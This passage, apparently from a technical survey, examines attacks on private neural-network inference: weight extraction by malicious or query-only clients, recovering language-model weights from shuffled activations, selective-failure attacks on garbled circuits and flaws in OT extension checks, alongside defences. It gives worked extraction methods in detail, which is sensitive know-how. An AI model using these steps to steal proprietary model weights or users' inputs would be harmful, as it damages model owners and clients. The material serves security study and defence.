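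The errors in the weights tended to be larger in layers closer to the output, except for the last layer. If errors had built up backwards through the network, they should have been largest in the early layers. Chen and Fan attribute the pattern to hidden values near the output that change both tied scores by almost the same amount.

If this average of 45.8 calls per parameter held for the whole model, extracting all 11.7 million parameters would take about 536 million calls. Chen and Fan report call counts and errors for each layer, but not the accuracy of a complete copy built from the recovered weights.

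The experiment also, in effect, simulated a private inference service rather than attacking a running one. Chen and Fan implemented the network in PyTorch, a standard machine learning library, and describe no run of a cryptographic protocol. As in a real attack, the simulated client chooses an input and a set of shifts and gets back a label. This is reasonable evidence that the extraction method works, since adding a number to one share certainly adds it to the shared value. It doesn't show how well the method would work with the coarser rounding and limited number range of a real protocol.

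### Labels, shuffling and noise

The attack needs far more queries when the server returns only labels. For ResNet-18, the attack on scores needs an estimated 11,700 queries, and SEEK needs about 45,800 times as many. Hiding the scores is therefore worth doing, but it doesn't stop a client with enough queries from recovering the weights.

The server could also shuffle the hidden values before each ReLU step, so that the client doesn't know which one it is shifting. ReLU acts on each value separately, so the server can restore the order afterwards. Chen and Fan say, without giving a derivation, that this makes their attack harder only by a constant factor. This is plausible if the server always uses the same secret order, because the client would recover the same values with the hidden units in a different order, which doesn't change what the network computes. A fresh order for every query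 seems harder to defeat, because successive shifts to the same position would land on different units. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Shuffling is Not Enough*, broke a related defence for protocols that let the client compute the ReLU on decrypted values.

Random noise is another low-overhead option. *RobPI* adds it to hidden values and scores, and reports that this cuts the success rate of malicious clients by about 92%, though those clients were trying to change the model's predictions, not recover its weights. Noise would probably hinder SEEK as well, because it makes the ties harder to detect. But a client could repeat each check and take the majority answer, so noise may again only raise the number of queries.

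### Protocols with no client step between layers

Fully homomorphic inference and a single garbled circuit for the whole network both rule out share-shifting, because the client never handles a share of a hidden value.

In fully homomorphic inference, the client sends an encrypted input, the server computes every layer on ciphertexts, and the client receives an encrypted result. The client can choose a strange input, but it cannot alter intermediate values, for example by adding 5 to a value before a ReLU and subtracting it afterwards.

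Fully encrypted inference is still very slow on an ordinary processor, but special hardware makes it much faster. *NPUFHE* (2026) measured 810.70 seconds on one processor core to classify a small image with ResNet-20, a 20-layer network. On an Ascend NPU, a chip built for neural networks, it took 9.87 seconds, including 19 bootstraps. Accuracy was 92.21%, compared with 92.41% without encryption. Delphi's online phase took 13 seconds in 2020 on the somewhat deeper ResNet-32, so fully encrypted inference on special hardware is now in the range of the early hybrid protocols. For larger images, *NeuJeans* (2023) ran ResNet-18, the network SEEK targeted, entirely under homomorphic encryption on a single graphics processor. It replaced ReLU with polynomials because this kind of encryption can only add and multiply.

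*XONN* (2019) points out that BFV, a widely used encryption scheme, does not by itself guarantee circuit privacy, the property that the returned ciphertext reveals nothing about the server's secret numbers beyond what the result reveals. The usual remedy is noise flooding, in which the server adds a large amount of noise to the ciphertext before returning it.

When one garbled circuit computes the whole network, the client picks its input labels once, by oblivious transfer. Choosing different labels only changes its input. Every hidden value exists only as labels that the client can neither read nor replace with those of another value, so it cannot shift the value.

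The main drawback of garbled circuits is the amount of communication. *Comparison of Fully Homomorphic Encryption and Garbled Circuit Techniques* (2025) measured 1.84 megabytes of data from the garbler for the first layer of a small network and 3.54 megabytes for the first two layers. The garbler must also build and send a new circuit for every inference. The homomorphic version needed about 150 megabytes of setup data, but only about 1 megabyte for each inference after that.

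Some kinds of garbled circuit are unsafe against a malicious client, even without shares between layers. *Toward Malicious Constant-Rate 2PC via Arithmetic Garbling* describes an attack on a scheme that garbles whole-number arithmetic directly instead of breaking it into logic gates. The attack uses an input that makes the computation overflow, which leaks information about the other party's input. In private inference, the other party's input would be the weights.

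A client that holds the device running the garbled network has another way to attack it. In *FaultyGarble*, Hashemi, Mehta and colleagues used a laser to change the processor's instructions, turning AND operations into XOR, and recovered weights layer by layer. Their attack targets engines that run on general-purpose processors and evaluate one layer at a time. It therefore threatens particular implementations, and does not show that a client can shift values inside a garbled circuit by sending false messages.

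## Extraction by clients that follow the protocol

Even a protocol that blocks every deviation has to give the client its answers, and Carlini and colleagues show that a client can use these answers to recover a small ReLU network. Their attack sends only black-box queries, so checking the client's messages would not detect it. They point out that work on private inference often assumes that the answers leak little and that recovering the network from them would be difficult.

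### Equivalent copies and imitations

Black-box queries can at best give the client a functionally equivalent copy, since rescaling or reordering hidden units never changes an answer. Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, list two other changes that no query can reveal: merging two units with the same weights, and removing a unit whose output the next layer does not use. In practice the copy's outputs match only approximately, so Carlini and colleagues define a match as outputs that differ by at most ε on all but a fraction δ of the inputs.

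An imitation is a looser copy, which the client makes by collecting answers to ordinary inputs and training its own network on them. Commercial distillation campaigns copy language models the same way. The imitation may do the task about as well as the original, but it can give different answers on unusual inputs, and its weights need not resemble the original's. The client doesn't need to know the original's architecture, and it can work with rounded or slightly noisy answers. An imitation may be enough for a competitor who just wants a working product, but a closer copy is more useful for finding inputs that fool the original or extracting traces of its training data.

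### Reading weights from a change in slope

The attack on returned scores relies on ReLU networks being piecewise linear. As the client moves the input along a line, the score changes at a constant rate until a hidden unit switches on or off. The slope then changes by an amount that depends on that unit's weights.

In the earlier network with two hidden units, the single score equals A's output minus twice B's output. A receives 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ − 2 and B receives *x*₁ + 3*x*₂ + 1. The client keeps *x*₂ at 0 and raises *x*₁ from 0 to 2. The score falls from −2 to −4 and then stays at −4. The client compares slopes and repeatedly halves the interval to find that the slope changes at *x*₁ = 1. This is a critical point, an input at which a unit receives exactly zero.

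The client then changes each input by a tiny amount on either side of that point and measures the slopes:

| | Slope in *x*₁ | Slope in *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Just below *x*₁ = 1 | −2 | −6 |
| Just above *x*₁ = 1 | 0 | −7 |
| Change | 2 | −1 |

B contributes −2 and −6 to both rows, so it cancels in the difference. The change equals A's weights, 2 and −1, multiplied by A's outgoing weight of 1. If the outgoing weight were 5, the client would see 10 and −5. It could still compute the ratio of A's weights, which is all a functionally equivalent copy needs from them, because the next layer can compensate for the scale. A receives 0 at the critical point (1, 0), so 2 plus the bias is 0 and the bias is −2.

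The client cannot tell from the slopes whether A switched on or off as *x*₁ rose. A unit with weights −2 and 1 and a bias of 2 would switch off at the same point and produce the same changes in slope. To find out which happened, the client looks for a step that changes A but not B. It has measured B in the same way and knows that B's weights are in the ratio 1 to 3, so adding 0.3 to *x*₁ and subtracting 0.1 from *x*₂ does not affect B. From (1, 0), this step raises the score from −4 to −3.3, while the opposite step leaves it at −4. A is therefore on in the direction of the first step, which fits the weights 2 and −1.

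Once the client knows the first layer, it can compute that layer itself and attack the next one. The next layer is harder to attack because the client can no longer set its inputs one at a time. On average, half of the units in the previous layer are off at any given point, and the weights leaving those units have no effect on the score there. The client has to find several critical points of the same unit, recover some of the weights at each, and join the pieces using the weights they share.

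### From three hidden layers to eight

Finding the signs was the main obstacle in 2020. The test used on A requires moving one hidden value at a time, which is usually impossible in deeper layers, so Carlini and colleagues tried every combination of signs. A layer of 256 units has 2²⁵⁶ of them. Canales-Martínez and colleagues replaced this search with the "neuron wiggle", in which the client picks a small input change that moves the target unit much more than the others. If the unit is off, its ReLU blocks the change, and if it is on, the score moves noticeably. A single test can give the wrong sign, so the client repeats it at about 200 critical points. On an image classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 units and 1.2 million parameters, this method found all the signs in 32 minutes on a 256-core computer.

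That experiment recovered only the signs. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) note in *Navigating the Deep* that it assumed the client already had the unsigned weights, which earlier attacks could not in practice recover past the third hidden layer. They traced this failure to two problems. In deeper layers, the client's equations often did not determine all the weights, and the old method returned wrong values anyway. The method also sometimes treated a slope change from a later layer as one from the layer under attack.

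With both problems fixed, Liu and colleagues extracted two networks from scores alone, each with eight hidden layers of eight units. One attack took about 2 hours on a desktop processor and the other about 20. For about a quarter of the inputs tested, the copies lack at least one weight that matters. On a third network, with 16 units per layer, the attack stopped at the seventh layer, where it recovered 12 of the 16 units imprecisely and missed the rest.

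The two successful attacks needed about 297 million queries for a network with 6,793 parameters and 933 million for one with 25,178, or around 40,000 queries per parameter.

### Extraction from labels alone

A client that sees only labels can look for ties between two classes, as in SEEK, but it has to reach them by changing the input. The inputs at which two classes tie form a surface that is flat except where it bends because a hidden unit switches on or off. The client uses the tilt of the surface on each side of a bend in place of the slopes above, and it can recover a unit's weights, up to scale and sign, from several bends caused by that unit.

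The first attack of this kind, in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024), needs a number of queries that doubles with every additional hidden unit. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024), presented at Eurocrypt 2025, reduced this to a polynomial number. A follow-up, *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), shows that the number of queries is not always polynomial, because some units are on for almost every input and the client rarely sees them switch.

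Another limitation of the 2025 attack is that, in its experiments, the signs in trained networks were found by reading the networks' internal values, which a real client cannot do. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, instead work out the signs from bends that the client has already collected, by comparing each unit's weights with the tilt of the surface on each side of a bend. They tested this method on networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 units, trained on small images of digits and clothing, and recovered every unit except those that are never or almost never on. The copies gave the same label as the originals on 98.5% to 100% of random noise inputs, but this is weak evidence that they would agree on real images.

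Two other papers from 2026 improve parts of the attack. *Normal Alignment* gives another way to recover signs without trying every combination. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* extends label-only extraction to LeNet-5, a small convolutional network.

### Querying compared with deviating

The table compares these attacks with the two in which the client shifts its shares. In the last two rows, calls per parameter is the total number of queries divided by the number of parameters in the network.

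| Attack | Client deviates | Output needed | Deepest network | Calls per parameter | What the client recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lehmkuhl and colleagues | yes | scores | 10 layers | 1 ÷ number of scores | exact weights |
| Chen and Fan | yes | label | 18 layers | 45.8 | exact weights, except for constants in the last layer |
| Carlini and colleagues | no | score | 3 hidden layers | 24 to 312 | functionally equivalent copy |
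| Liu and colleagues | no | scores | 8 hidden layers | about 40,000 | equivalent copy on about three quarters of inputs |
| Ito and colleagues | no | label | 6 hidden layers | 390,000 to 7.5 million | copy that gives the same label on at least 98% of random inputs |

A client that only sends queries cannot set hidden values directly. It has to search for inputs that produce useful hidden values, and the search gets harder with every layer.

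Extraction takes many queries even for tiny networks. If a client sent queries one after another at Gazelle's speed of 30 milliseconds each, the largest extraction by Carlini and colleagues would take about a day, and the one of the two eight-layer attacks that needs fewer queries would take more than three months. The label-only attacks, with 5.3 billion and 106 billion queries, would take about 5 and 100 years. A client could send queries in parallel, but it would still have to pay for all of them.

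Rounding also hinders these attacks, which assume high-precision arithmetic, typically 64-bit floating point. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) gives this assumption as one reason why the attacks do not apply to its larger convolutional networks, which use 16-bit numbers. If a private inference protocol keeps 18 binary places, scores come in steps of about 0.000004, so a client that moves an input by 0.001 can miscalculate the slope by about 0.004. A longer step would reduce the error, but another unit might switch before the step ends. Since small errors in early layers already stop these attacks on 64-bit networks, fixed-point rounding probably protects deeper networks quite well, even though its purpose is speed.

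### Protocols that show the client shuffled activations

These limits apply when the client sees only the final output. Some faster protocols reveal much more to the client. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* that non-linear layers take up roughly 75% to 90% of the running time in secure inference on transformers. A protocol can avoid most of that time by letting the client see the inputs to each non-linear layer, called activations, and compute the layer's function on them in plaintext. This can make inference tens of times faster.

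A client that saw the inputs and outputs of each linear layer could solve for the layer's weights. The server therefore shuffles the activations into a new random order for every query before revealing them to the client, and restores the order afterwards. A list of 100 values has more than 10¹⁵⁷ possible orders, too many for the client to guess the right one.

Li and colleagues showed that the client can put two shuffled activation lists into the same order without guessing, if the lists were almost the same before shuffling. Suppose the client sees (0.84, 0.31, −1.20) and (−1.21, 0.83, 0.32). It can pair each number in the first list with the nearest one in the second and reorder the second list to match, which gives (0.83, 0.32, −1.21). For lists of thousands of values, they use the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method that finds the pairing with the smallest total squared difference.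 The client still doesn't know the true order.

A client can get nearly equal activations by sending the same prompt repeatedly. The usual method for dropping the lowest bits of a secret-shared value adds a random error in the last remaining bit, so the activations differ slightly each time. The client relies on this error because the input to a language model is text, and it cannot change a word by 0.001.

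The client then solves a system of linear equations for each layer. A layer with 2,048 inputs requires at least 2,048 aligned lists, and each query provides one list for every layer. The lists are so similar that small errors have a large effect on the solution. Li and colleagues therefore used 16 times the minimum number of queries and ignored the directions in which the lists barely vary. The recovered units are in an unknown order, but the order is consistent from one layer to the next, so the copy still works.

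They tested the attack on two small language models, using 32,768 queries for Pythia-70m and about 49,000 for GPT-2. In the Pythia layers they checked that had 2,048 values, the client correctly paired at least 2,046 on average at 18 binary places and at least 1,996 at 14. Most recovered weights were off by between 0.0001 and 0.01, though the error reached 0.077 in one type of GPT-2 layer. These errors made the copies worse at predicting a standard collection of Wikipedia text, raising perplexity from 21.11 to 47.92 for GPT-2 and from 31.81 to 44.46 for Pythia. At most six minutes of further training brought perplexity down to 21.15 and 32.43, close to the originals.

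Li and colleagues estimate that the queries cost less than one dollar per model at the prices of an ordinary commercial API, since the client can ask for one-word answers. A private inference service would probably charge more per query, but the attack would be cheap even at a hundred times the price. For Pythia-70m, the attack takes about one query for every 2,100 parameters, far fewer than any of the black-box attacks.

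Some variants of the protocol privately compute more of the attention step (in which the model weighs earlier words against each other). The client can then recover only certain products of weight matrices. Li and colleagues do not solve for one of these products because the number of unknowns grows with the square of the model's width. They also report that accuracy falls as models get larger, so their results on two small models may not carry over to those companies now sell.

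The client in this attack is semi-honest. It repeats a prompt, as any customer may, and reads values that the protocol reveals to it. Malicious security would not prevent the leak, because even an honest run gives the client the shuffled activations. The trusted party in the ideal world would have to give the client those activations too, so a proof could show only that the client learns nothing beyond them.

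The fix has to change what the client sees. Li and colleagues suggest either adding noise or computing layer normalisation in private. Noise can help only partly, because too much of it spoils the model's answers. Layer normalisation rescales each list of activations, and protecting it adds less overhead than protecting the other non-linear functions. If it were hidden, the client would lack either the input or the output of each linear layer. Li and colleagues expect this to make recovery impossible, but report no experiment on it.

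### Searching for adversarial inputs

A "malicious client" can also be one that sends only permitted messages. In *RobPI*, the term means a client that looks for an adversarial input, such as a photograph with small changes that make a face recognition system accept the wrong person. No check on shares or ciphertexts would stop this, because the altered photograph is a valid input.

In the attack, the client breaks an ordinary image into patterns, from broad variations in brightness to fine detail. It begins with the broadest pattern, adding a little of it to the image and requesting the scores. If the score of the correct class falls, the client keeps the change. Otherwise it tries subtracting the pattern. The client makes larger changes with broad patterns because they tend to affect the scores more.

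On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the attack made the model assign 94% of the images to a class the client chose, using about 200 queries per image. An earlier method of the same kind succeeded on 74% with about 300. The abstract of *RobPI* claims three to eight times fewer queries, but these averages show a reduction of about a third, and almost no reduction when any wrong class counts as success.

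The noise that *RobPI* adds to the scores often makes the client misjudge whether a change helped. With a network trained to cope with the noise, 92% of attempts to reach a chosen class failed, as did 63% of attempts to reach any wrong class. A client can respond by sending each image several times and averaging the scores. With three repeats, the failure rate for a chosen class fell to 84%, but with five it returned to 92% because the repeats used up the experiment's limit of about 300 queries per image. The protection therefore depends partly on limiting queries.

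*RobPI* also proposes noise with an average of 3 instead of 0, and reports that this brings the failure rate back to 91%. It is hard to see why the change would have this effect, because the client compares the scores from two queries and a constant offset in both cancels out.

### What the server can still see and limit

An ordinary prediction service can inspect its customers' queries, and extraction queries stand out. Many differ from one another by a tiny amount in one input value, or lie along a straight line. Liu and colleagues searched among inputs with values up to 1,000, which no normally scaled photograph would contain. In the attack on shuffled activations, the client sends one prompt tens of thousands of times.

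Private inference hides all of this from the server. The client protects each query with fresh randomness, so 30,000 copies of a prompt look like unrelated messages. The server could run a detector inside the protocol, as it runs the model, but this would add computation to every customer's queries. A detector that compares queries would also have to store earlier ones in protected form, and each alarm would reveal something about a customer's input.

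The server still knows which account sent a query and when, so it can limit the rate. Suppose it allows each account 1,000 queries a day:

| Attack | Queries | Time at 1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial search on one image (*RobPI*) | about 200 | about 5 hours |
| Share-shifting with scores, ResNet-18 (estimate) | 11,700 | 12 days |
| Shuffled activations, Pythia-70m | 32,768 | 33 days |
| Black-box with scores, 100,000 parameters | about 3 million | 8 years |
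| Black-box with scores, eight hidden layers | 297 million | over 800 years |

A query limit like this is a strong defence against black-box extraction only if the protocol also stops clients from deviating and keeps activations hidden. It is much weaker if a client can split its queries across many accounts and the server cannot compare the encrypted queries to link them.

Noise on the scores also works well against slope measurements, because the client divides a small difference between two scores by a small step. If the noise is typically 0.01 and the step is 0.001, the calculated slope is off by about 14. Averaging reduces the error only with the square root of the number of repeats, so getting it down to 0.01 would take about two million repeats of the same pair of queries. With a step of 0.1, 200 repeats would be enough. The noise therefore protects best where hidden units switch close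 together, because the client has to use small steps there. The server could prevent averaging by making the noise depend on the input, so that repeated queries return the same answer, but it would have to compute that noise inside the protocol.

Changing how the network is trained has been less successful. Kurian and Aysu proposed a training method as the first defence against this kind of extraction, but *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) describes an attack that defeats it.

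Adding noise to the answers is much less effective against imitation. Training on many answers averages out random errors, and the noise has to be small enough that honest customers still get the right class most of the time. An imitator can train on the same mostly correct answers, so limiting queries mainly makes imitation slower and more expensive.

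## Leaks through selective failures and aborts

Query limits do little against a party that attacks the garbled circuits or the oblivious transfers. In Delphi the server builds the garbled circuits, so it can build one that fails only when the client's data has a certain property, then learn whether the data has that property by seeing whether the circuit fails. The client receives its labels by oblivious transfer, and if the protocol uses a weak form of oblivious transfer, the client can cheat to obtain labels it should not have.

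### A server that sabotages a garbled circuit

In the Delphi layer from before, with a weight of 3 and arithmetic modulo 100, the circuit subtracts the client's *y* from the server's *z* and then finds the sign of the result to compute ReLU. One wire carries this sign, with one label for "negative" and another for "zero or positive". A malicious server replaces the "negative" label in the gate's table with a random string.

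When the input is 5, the hidden value is 15, so the client unlocks the good label and the session ends normally. When the input is −4, the client sends 36 and the server computes 3 × 36 + 17 = 125, which wraps to 25. The circuit then computes 25 − 37 = −12, and the client unlocks the random string. That string cannot decrypt the next gate, so the evaluation fails and the server learns that the hidden value was negative. Cryptographers call this a selective failure because the corruption makes the protocol fail only for some values of a secret.

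The attack works even if the client never reports an error. In some garbling schemes, the client finds that no row of the table decrypts, and stops. In others, any string decrypts a row to some output, so the client continues with meaningless labels and returns them at the end of the ReLU. The server then finds that it cannot decode them.

A server can also leave the circuit unchanged and corrupt a label it offers in the oblivious transfers. *Reuse It Or Lose It* (2015) lists this among the standard attacks by a malicious garbler and reports that it reveals up to one bit. In Delphi, that bit comes from *y* or from the mask *r*₂. The client picks a new *r*₂ for every session, so the server cannot combine bits from different sessions to recover a mask. The sign of a hidden value is more useful to the server because it depends on the client's actual input.

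If the client never checks the circuits, the server can learn private values without causing any failures. The same work notes that a garbler can build a circuit that outputs the evaluator's input. In Delphi the output labels go back to the server, so it could leave out the step that adds *r*₂ and receive 15 instead of 85. That would spoil the client's final result, but with textbook garbling the server can avoid this. It writes all four rows of each table, so it can put four different labels in an output gate that should have only two. The returned label then reveals both of the gate's input bits as well as its output. If one of those inputs is a bit of *r*₂, the server can collect the whole mask this way and subtract it, while the client still gets the right answer.

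### What repeated sessions reveal

A malicious server can choose its weights, since they are its own input. It can set up a hidden unit that subtracts 500 from one number in the client's input, so the unit's sign shows whether that number is below 500. If the number lies between 0 and 1,023, ten such comparisons with different thresholds determine it.

The server needs the same input in each session, and a client that retries after an error provides it. The server can read the answer and then drop the connection, whatever the answer, so that the client tries again. Ten retries on one medical scan give the server ten answers about it. At one bit per session, a 28 × 28 image with 256 shades of grey would take 6,272 sessions. But Delphi's client returns labels for each ReLU separately. If the client does not stop at the first bad label, a server whose first layer has 784 hidden units can test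 every pixel at once and recover the whole image in eight sessions.

The client can sometimes tell a deliberately corrupted garbled table from a network error. An ordinary encrypted connection rejects messages altered in transit, so if a table arrives intact but fails to decrypt, the likely cause is a software bug or sabotage. However, the client sees this evidence only when its secret has the value that triggers the failure. If the server drops the connection instead, the client can't distinguish that from an outage.

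An evaluator also cannot report the attack without revealing part of its input. Lindell and Pinkas, in *An Efficient Protocol for Secure Two-Party Computation*, describe a garbler that corrupts the label for 0 on one input bit. The evaluator notices the corruption only if its bit is 0, so complaining would reveal the bit to the garbler.

### Encoding the client's input

Lindell and Pinkas protect the labels sent by oblivious transfer by splitting each input bit into *s* random bits whose XOR is the original bit. XOR gives 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1. With *s* = 3, the client encodes 0 as 000, 011, 101 or 110, and 1 as 100, 010, 001 or 111, choosing at random. If a server corrupts the label for 1 on one of the three wires, the evaluation fails half the time, whatever the input bit is.

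To learn anything, the server has to corrupt a label on each of the three wires. If it corrupts the three labels for 1, the evaluation succeeds only on 000. The evaluation then fails three times in four if the real bit is 0, and always if it is 1. The difference between these failure rates is 1/4 and halves with each added bit. With *s* = 40, it is about one in 550 billion.

The simple form of the encoding multiplies the number of transfers by *s*. A 32-bit ReLU in Delphi takes two numbers from the client, so it needs 64 transfers, and 40-fold encoding would raise that to 2,560. Lindell and Pinkas also give a version in which the number of transfers grows with the larger of *s* and the number of input bits, instead of with their product.

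### Checking the circuits

Encoding does not protect the sign wire, which lies inside the circuit. To protect it, the client needs some assurance that the server built the circuit correctly. In cut-and-choose, the server sends many garbled copies of the circuit, the client picks half at random, and the server opens these for inspection. The client evaluates the remaining copies and takes the majority result.

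When the copies disagree, the client knows that the server cheated, but it must still take the majority and carry on as if nothing had happened, because stopping would leak information about its input. Lindell and Pinkas consider a server that builds one bad copy, which XORs the correct result with the first bit of the client's input. Half the time, the client does not open this copy. It then sees a disagreement only if the bit is 1, so stopping would reveal the bit.

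If the client opens 20 of 40 copies, the server needs 11 bad ones among the other 20 to control the majority. The chance that the client opens none of the 11 is about one in 14,000. Adding copies shrinks this chance exponentially but increases communication. Rathee and colleagues count 32,256 bits for a garbled 32-bit ReLU, so 40 copies take about 160 kilobytes for a single ReLU.

The server must also enter the same number in every copy, because otherwise the majority result could reveal something the agreed function would not. Lindell and Pinkas enforce this with commitments, which hide a value while preventing the server from changing it later. Their formula gives about 105,000 commitments for a 32-bit server input and 40 copies. Since Delphi's server receives the output of each ReLU, the client must also return the majority result without showing which copies disagreed. In Lindell and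 Pinkas's protocol, each circuit hides the server's output under a secret pad and attaches a MAC, so the client can return one result without being able to read it or alter it undetected.

Private inference evaluates the same ReLU circuit thousands of times, so it would make sense to spread the checking over the whole batch. *On Cut-and-Choose Oblivious Transfer and Its Variants* reports that XOR encoding no longer seems to work with standard garbling techniques in the best protocols for repeated evaluations. Multistage cut-and-choose OT can handle selective failures in these protocols instead.

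Authenticated garbling avoids the copies. The two parties produce one circuit together and, for every wire, share a secret random bit that determines whether 0 and 1 are swapped in the tables. The server therefore doesn't know which row stands for which real values. It can still corrupt a row, but the client reaches that row with the same probability whatever its data, so a failure reveals nothing about that data. MACs stop the server from substituting a different valid entry. The drawback is that the parties have to prepare authenticated random bits for every gate. *Actively secure garbled circuits with constant communication overhead in the plain model*, by Hazay, Ishai and Venkitasubramaniam, takes a different approach that needs only a constant factor more communication than ordinary garbling. The overhead of earlier protocols of that type grew slowly with the size of the problem.

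Client-malicious protocols use none of these repairs to protect the client, because they assume that the server builds its circuits honestly.

### A client that makes inconsistent choices

A malicious client can exploit OT extension, which typically uses 128 slow transfers to produce all the fast ones. *Extending Oblivious Transfers Efficiently*, by Ishai, Kilian and colleagues, introduced the classic design. It is secure against any malicious sender, so in Delphi a server can't use it to learn the client's choices. But the paper also shows that the basic version is not secure against a malicious receiver, which in Delphi is the client.

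A version with four slow transfers instead of 128 shows why. The roles are reversed in the slow transfers, so the server is the receiver and uses four secret bits, say 1011, as its choices. For each fast transfer, the client picks a random row of four bits, say 0110. It should then make the same choice in all four columns, either 0000 to get message 0 or 1111 to get message 1. The server receives the client's row with a bit flipped wherever the client's choice and the server's secret bit are both 1.

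The server hides message 0 with a hash (a scrambled fingerprint) of the row it received. It hides message 1 with a hash of that row XORed with its secret, which here means flipping the first, third and fourth bits:

| Client's choices | Row the server receives | Row hiding message 0 | Row hiding message 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 0110 | 0110 | 1101 |
| 1111 | 1101 | 1101 | 0110 |
| 1000 | 1110 | 1110 | 0101 |

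An honest client knows only 0110, which opens exactly one message in each of the first two cases. The client would need the secret to open the other message.

The last line of the table shows the attack. The client chooses 1 in the first column only, so the server's row depends on a single secret bit. The row hiding message 0 is 1110 if that bit is 1 and 0110 if it is 0. The client tries both, and if it already knows message 0, it can see which one was right. *On Doerner et al's modifications to Extended Random OT* (2021) traces the weakness to this isolation of individual bits, which makes them easy to guess.

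Repeating this for every column reveals the whole secret, and therefore both messages in every transfer. Ishai and colleagues add that the server cannot detect this, because the rows it receives still look random. With 128 columns, the client needs 128 transfers, which two 32-bit ReLUs in Delphi provide.

The client must recognise the right message, but the messages in a garbled circuit are random labels. If the scheme lets the evaluator tell whether a row decrypted correctly, the evaluator can test each candidate label on a gate.

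### What both labels expose

The client holds both labels for each of its input wires, so it can evaluate the same garbled circuit repeatedly with different values of *y*. It cannot decode the output labels, but it can see when two evaluations produce the same ones.

In the Delphi example, the server's number *z* is 52. The ReLU returns 1 if the client enters *y* = 51, and 0 if it enters 52 or 53. Since *r*₂ stays the same, 52 and 53 produce identical output labels, and 51 produces different ones. The client finds *z* by searching for the point where the labels change, then subtracts its true *y* of 37 to get the hidden value 15. With 32-bit numbers, a binary search takes about 32 evaluations, all on the client's own machine.

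The client can do this for every ReLU in the network. It then knows the inputs and outputs of each linear layer, except the last layer's outputs, for which it needs the scores. It can solve linear equations to find the weights. Hiding the scores would protect only the last layer. In exact arithmetic, the client needs about as many queries as the widest layer has inputs, because each query gives equations for all layers at once.

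The loss is greater in many systems. As o1Labs' *OT Extension* explains, common garbling optimisations call for a form of OT in which the two messages always differ by the same secret. If this secret is also the difference between the two labels on every wire of the circuit, a client that learns it can turn any label into its opposite, including labels on the output wires. The client can then return valid labels for a false result, so Delphi would lose its protection against tampering with outputs.

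### The consistency check

Ishai and colleagues proposed cut-and-choose here too, which multiplies the work of the fast transfers by a security parameter such as 40. *Actively Secure OT Extension with Optimal Overhead* (Keller, Orsini and Scholl, 2015) replaced this with one check on a random combination of all the transfers. In the paper's measurements, the check added at most 5% to the running time, and the extra communication does not grow with the number of transfers.

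The check uses the fact that after an honest transfer, the server's row equals the client's row plus the client's choice times the server's secret. Here it is in ordinary arithmetic, with a secret of 7:

| Transfer | Client's choice | Client's number | Server's number | Random multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 5 | 12 | 2 |

The parties draw the multipliers together after the transfers. The client multiplies each of its choices by the matching multiplier and adds up the results, which gives 3. It does the same with its numbers, which gives 24, and sends both totals to the server. The server's total is 45, which equals 24 + 3 × 7, so the check passes. Real systems do this with 128-bit values in binary arithmetic, and add extra random transfers so that the totals do not reveal the client's choices.

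The secret 7 is 111 in binary, or 4 + 2 + 1. Suppose the client cheats in transfer B by choosing 1 only in the column worth 4. The server's number for B is then 6 instead of 9, and its total is 42. To pass, the client has to send 21 instead of 24, and it can work out this correction only by guessing that the other two bits of the secret are both 1. A client that cheats in many columns has to guess many bits correctly.

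The check ensures that the client makes one consistent choice in each transfer, but not that the choice is correct. A Delphi client that enters 27 instead of 37 makes consistent choices, so it passes the check. The 5% overhead therefore does not protect against the share-shifting attacks, which *Muse* prevents by replacing this use of OT.

### The correction to the proof

Roy showed in *SoftSpokenOT* (2022) that the original security proof is wrong. The client sees the multipliers before it sends its totals and can adapt the totals to them, but the proof treats the multipliers as if the parties drew them after the client had decided how to cheat. Roy constructed a counterexample to the central lemma, though he judged the protocol still secure enough in practice. His strongest attack applies only to special parameters, and at the usual 128-bit level it would succeed with a probability of about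 2⁻⁷⁷.

A similar mistake had serious consequences in a protocol by Patra, Sarkar and Suresh. Their check adds the columns together to save communication, so a cheating client can divide the 256 secret bits into eight groups of 32 and guess only whether each group contains an odd number of ones. The chance that all eight guesses are correct is 1 in 256. If they are, the client can find the individual bits with about 17 billion hash computations, which an ordinary computer can easily do.

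Diamond's *On the Security of KOS* later proved that the original check of Keller and colleagues is secure if the security parameter is large enough. To guarantee that an attacker making 2⁸⁰ hash computations succeeds with probability at most 2⁻⁴⁰, the proof needs a parameter of 5,122 instead of 128, which Diamond calls barely practical. He also gives evidence that a much better result would need new ideas.

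Keller and colleagues have since published a revised check, which is a special case of Roy's and about as efficient as the original, so new systems have little reason to use the original. Existing systems that use it are probably safe, but at normal sizes this is because no practical attack is known, not because their security has been proved. Protection against malicious clients also no longer has to make OT slower. On a one-gigabit network, Roy's own protocol ran almost five times as fast as the design of Ishai and colleagues because it sends a fifth of the data.

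### When stopping gives something away

Even a sound check of this type leaks a little. A client that cheats in a way that depends on one secret bit passes if it guessed the bit correctly and fails otherwise, so it learns the bit either way. If it tries to learn 40 bits in one run, it passes only about once in a trillion attempts, so a single run is safe. Roy's security definition explicitly allows this leak by letting the malicious party submit a guess about the secret and aborting the protocol if the guess is wrong.

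The leak becomes dangerous if the server keeps the slow transfers after an abort and reuses the secret in later sessions to save setup time. A client that learns one bit per session then has all 128 after 128 sessions, about half of which abort. The server can prevent this by discarding the setup after a failed check and starting again with a fresh secret. It can also refuse further service to that client, since an honest client with working software never fails the check.

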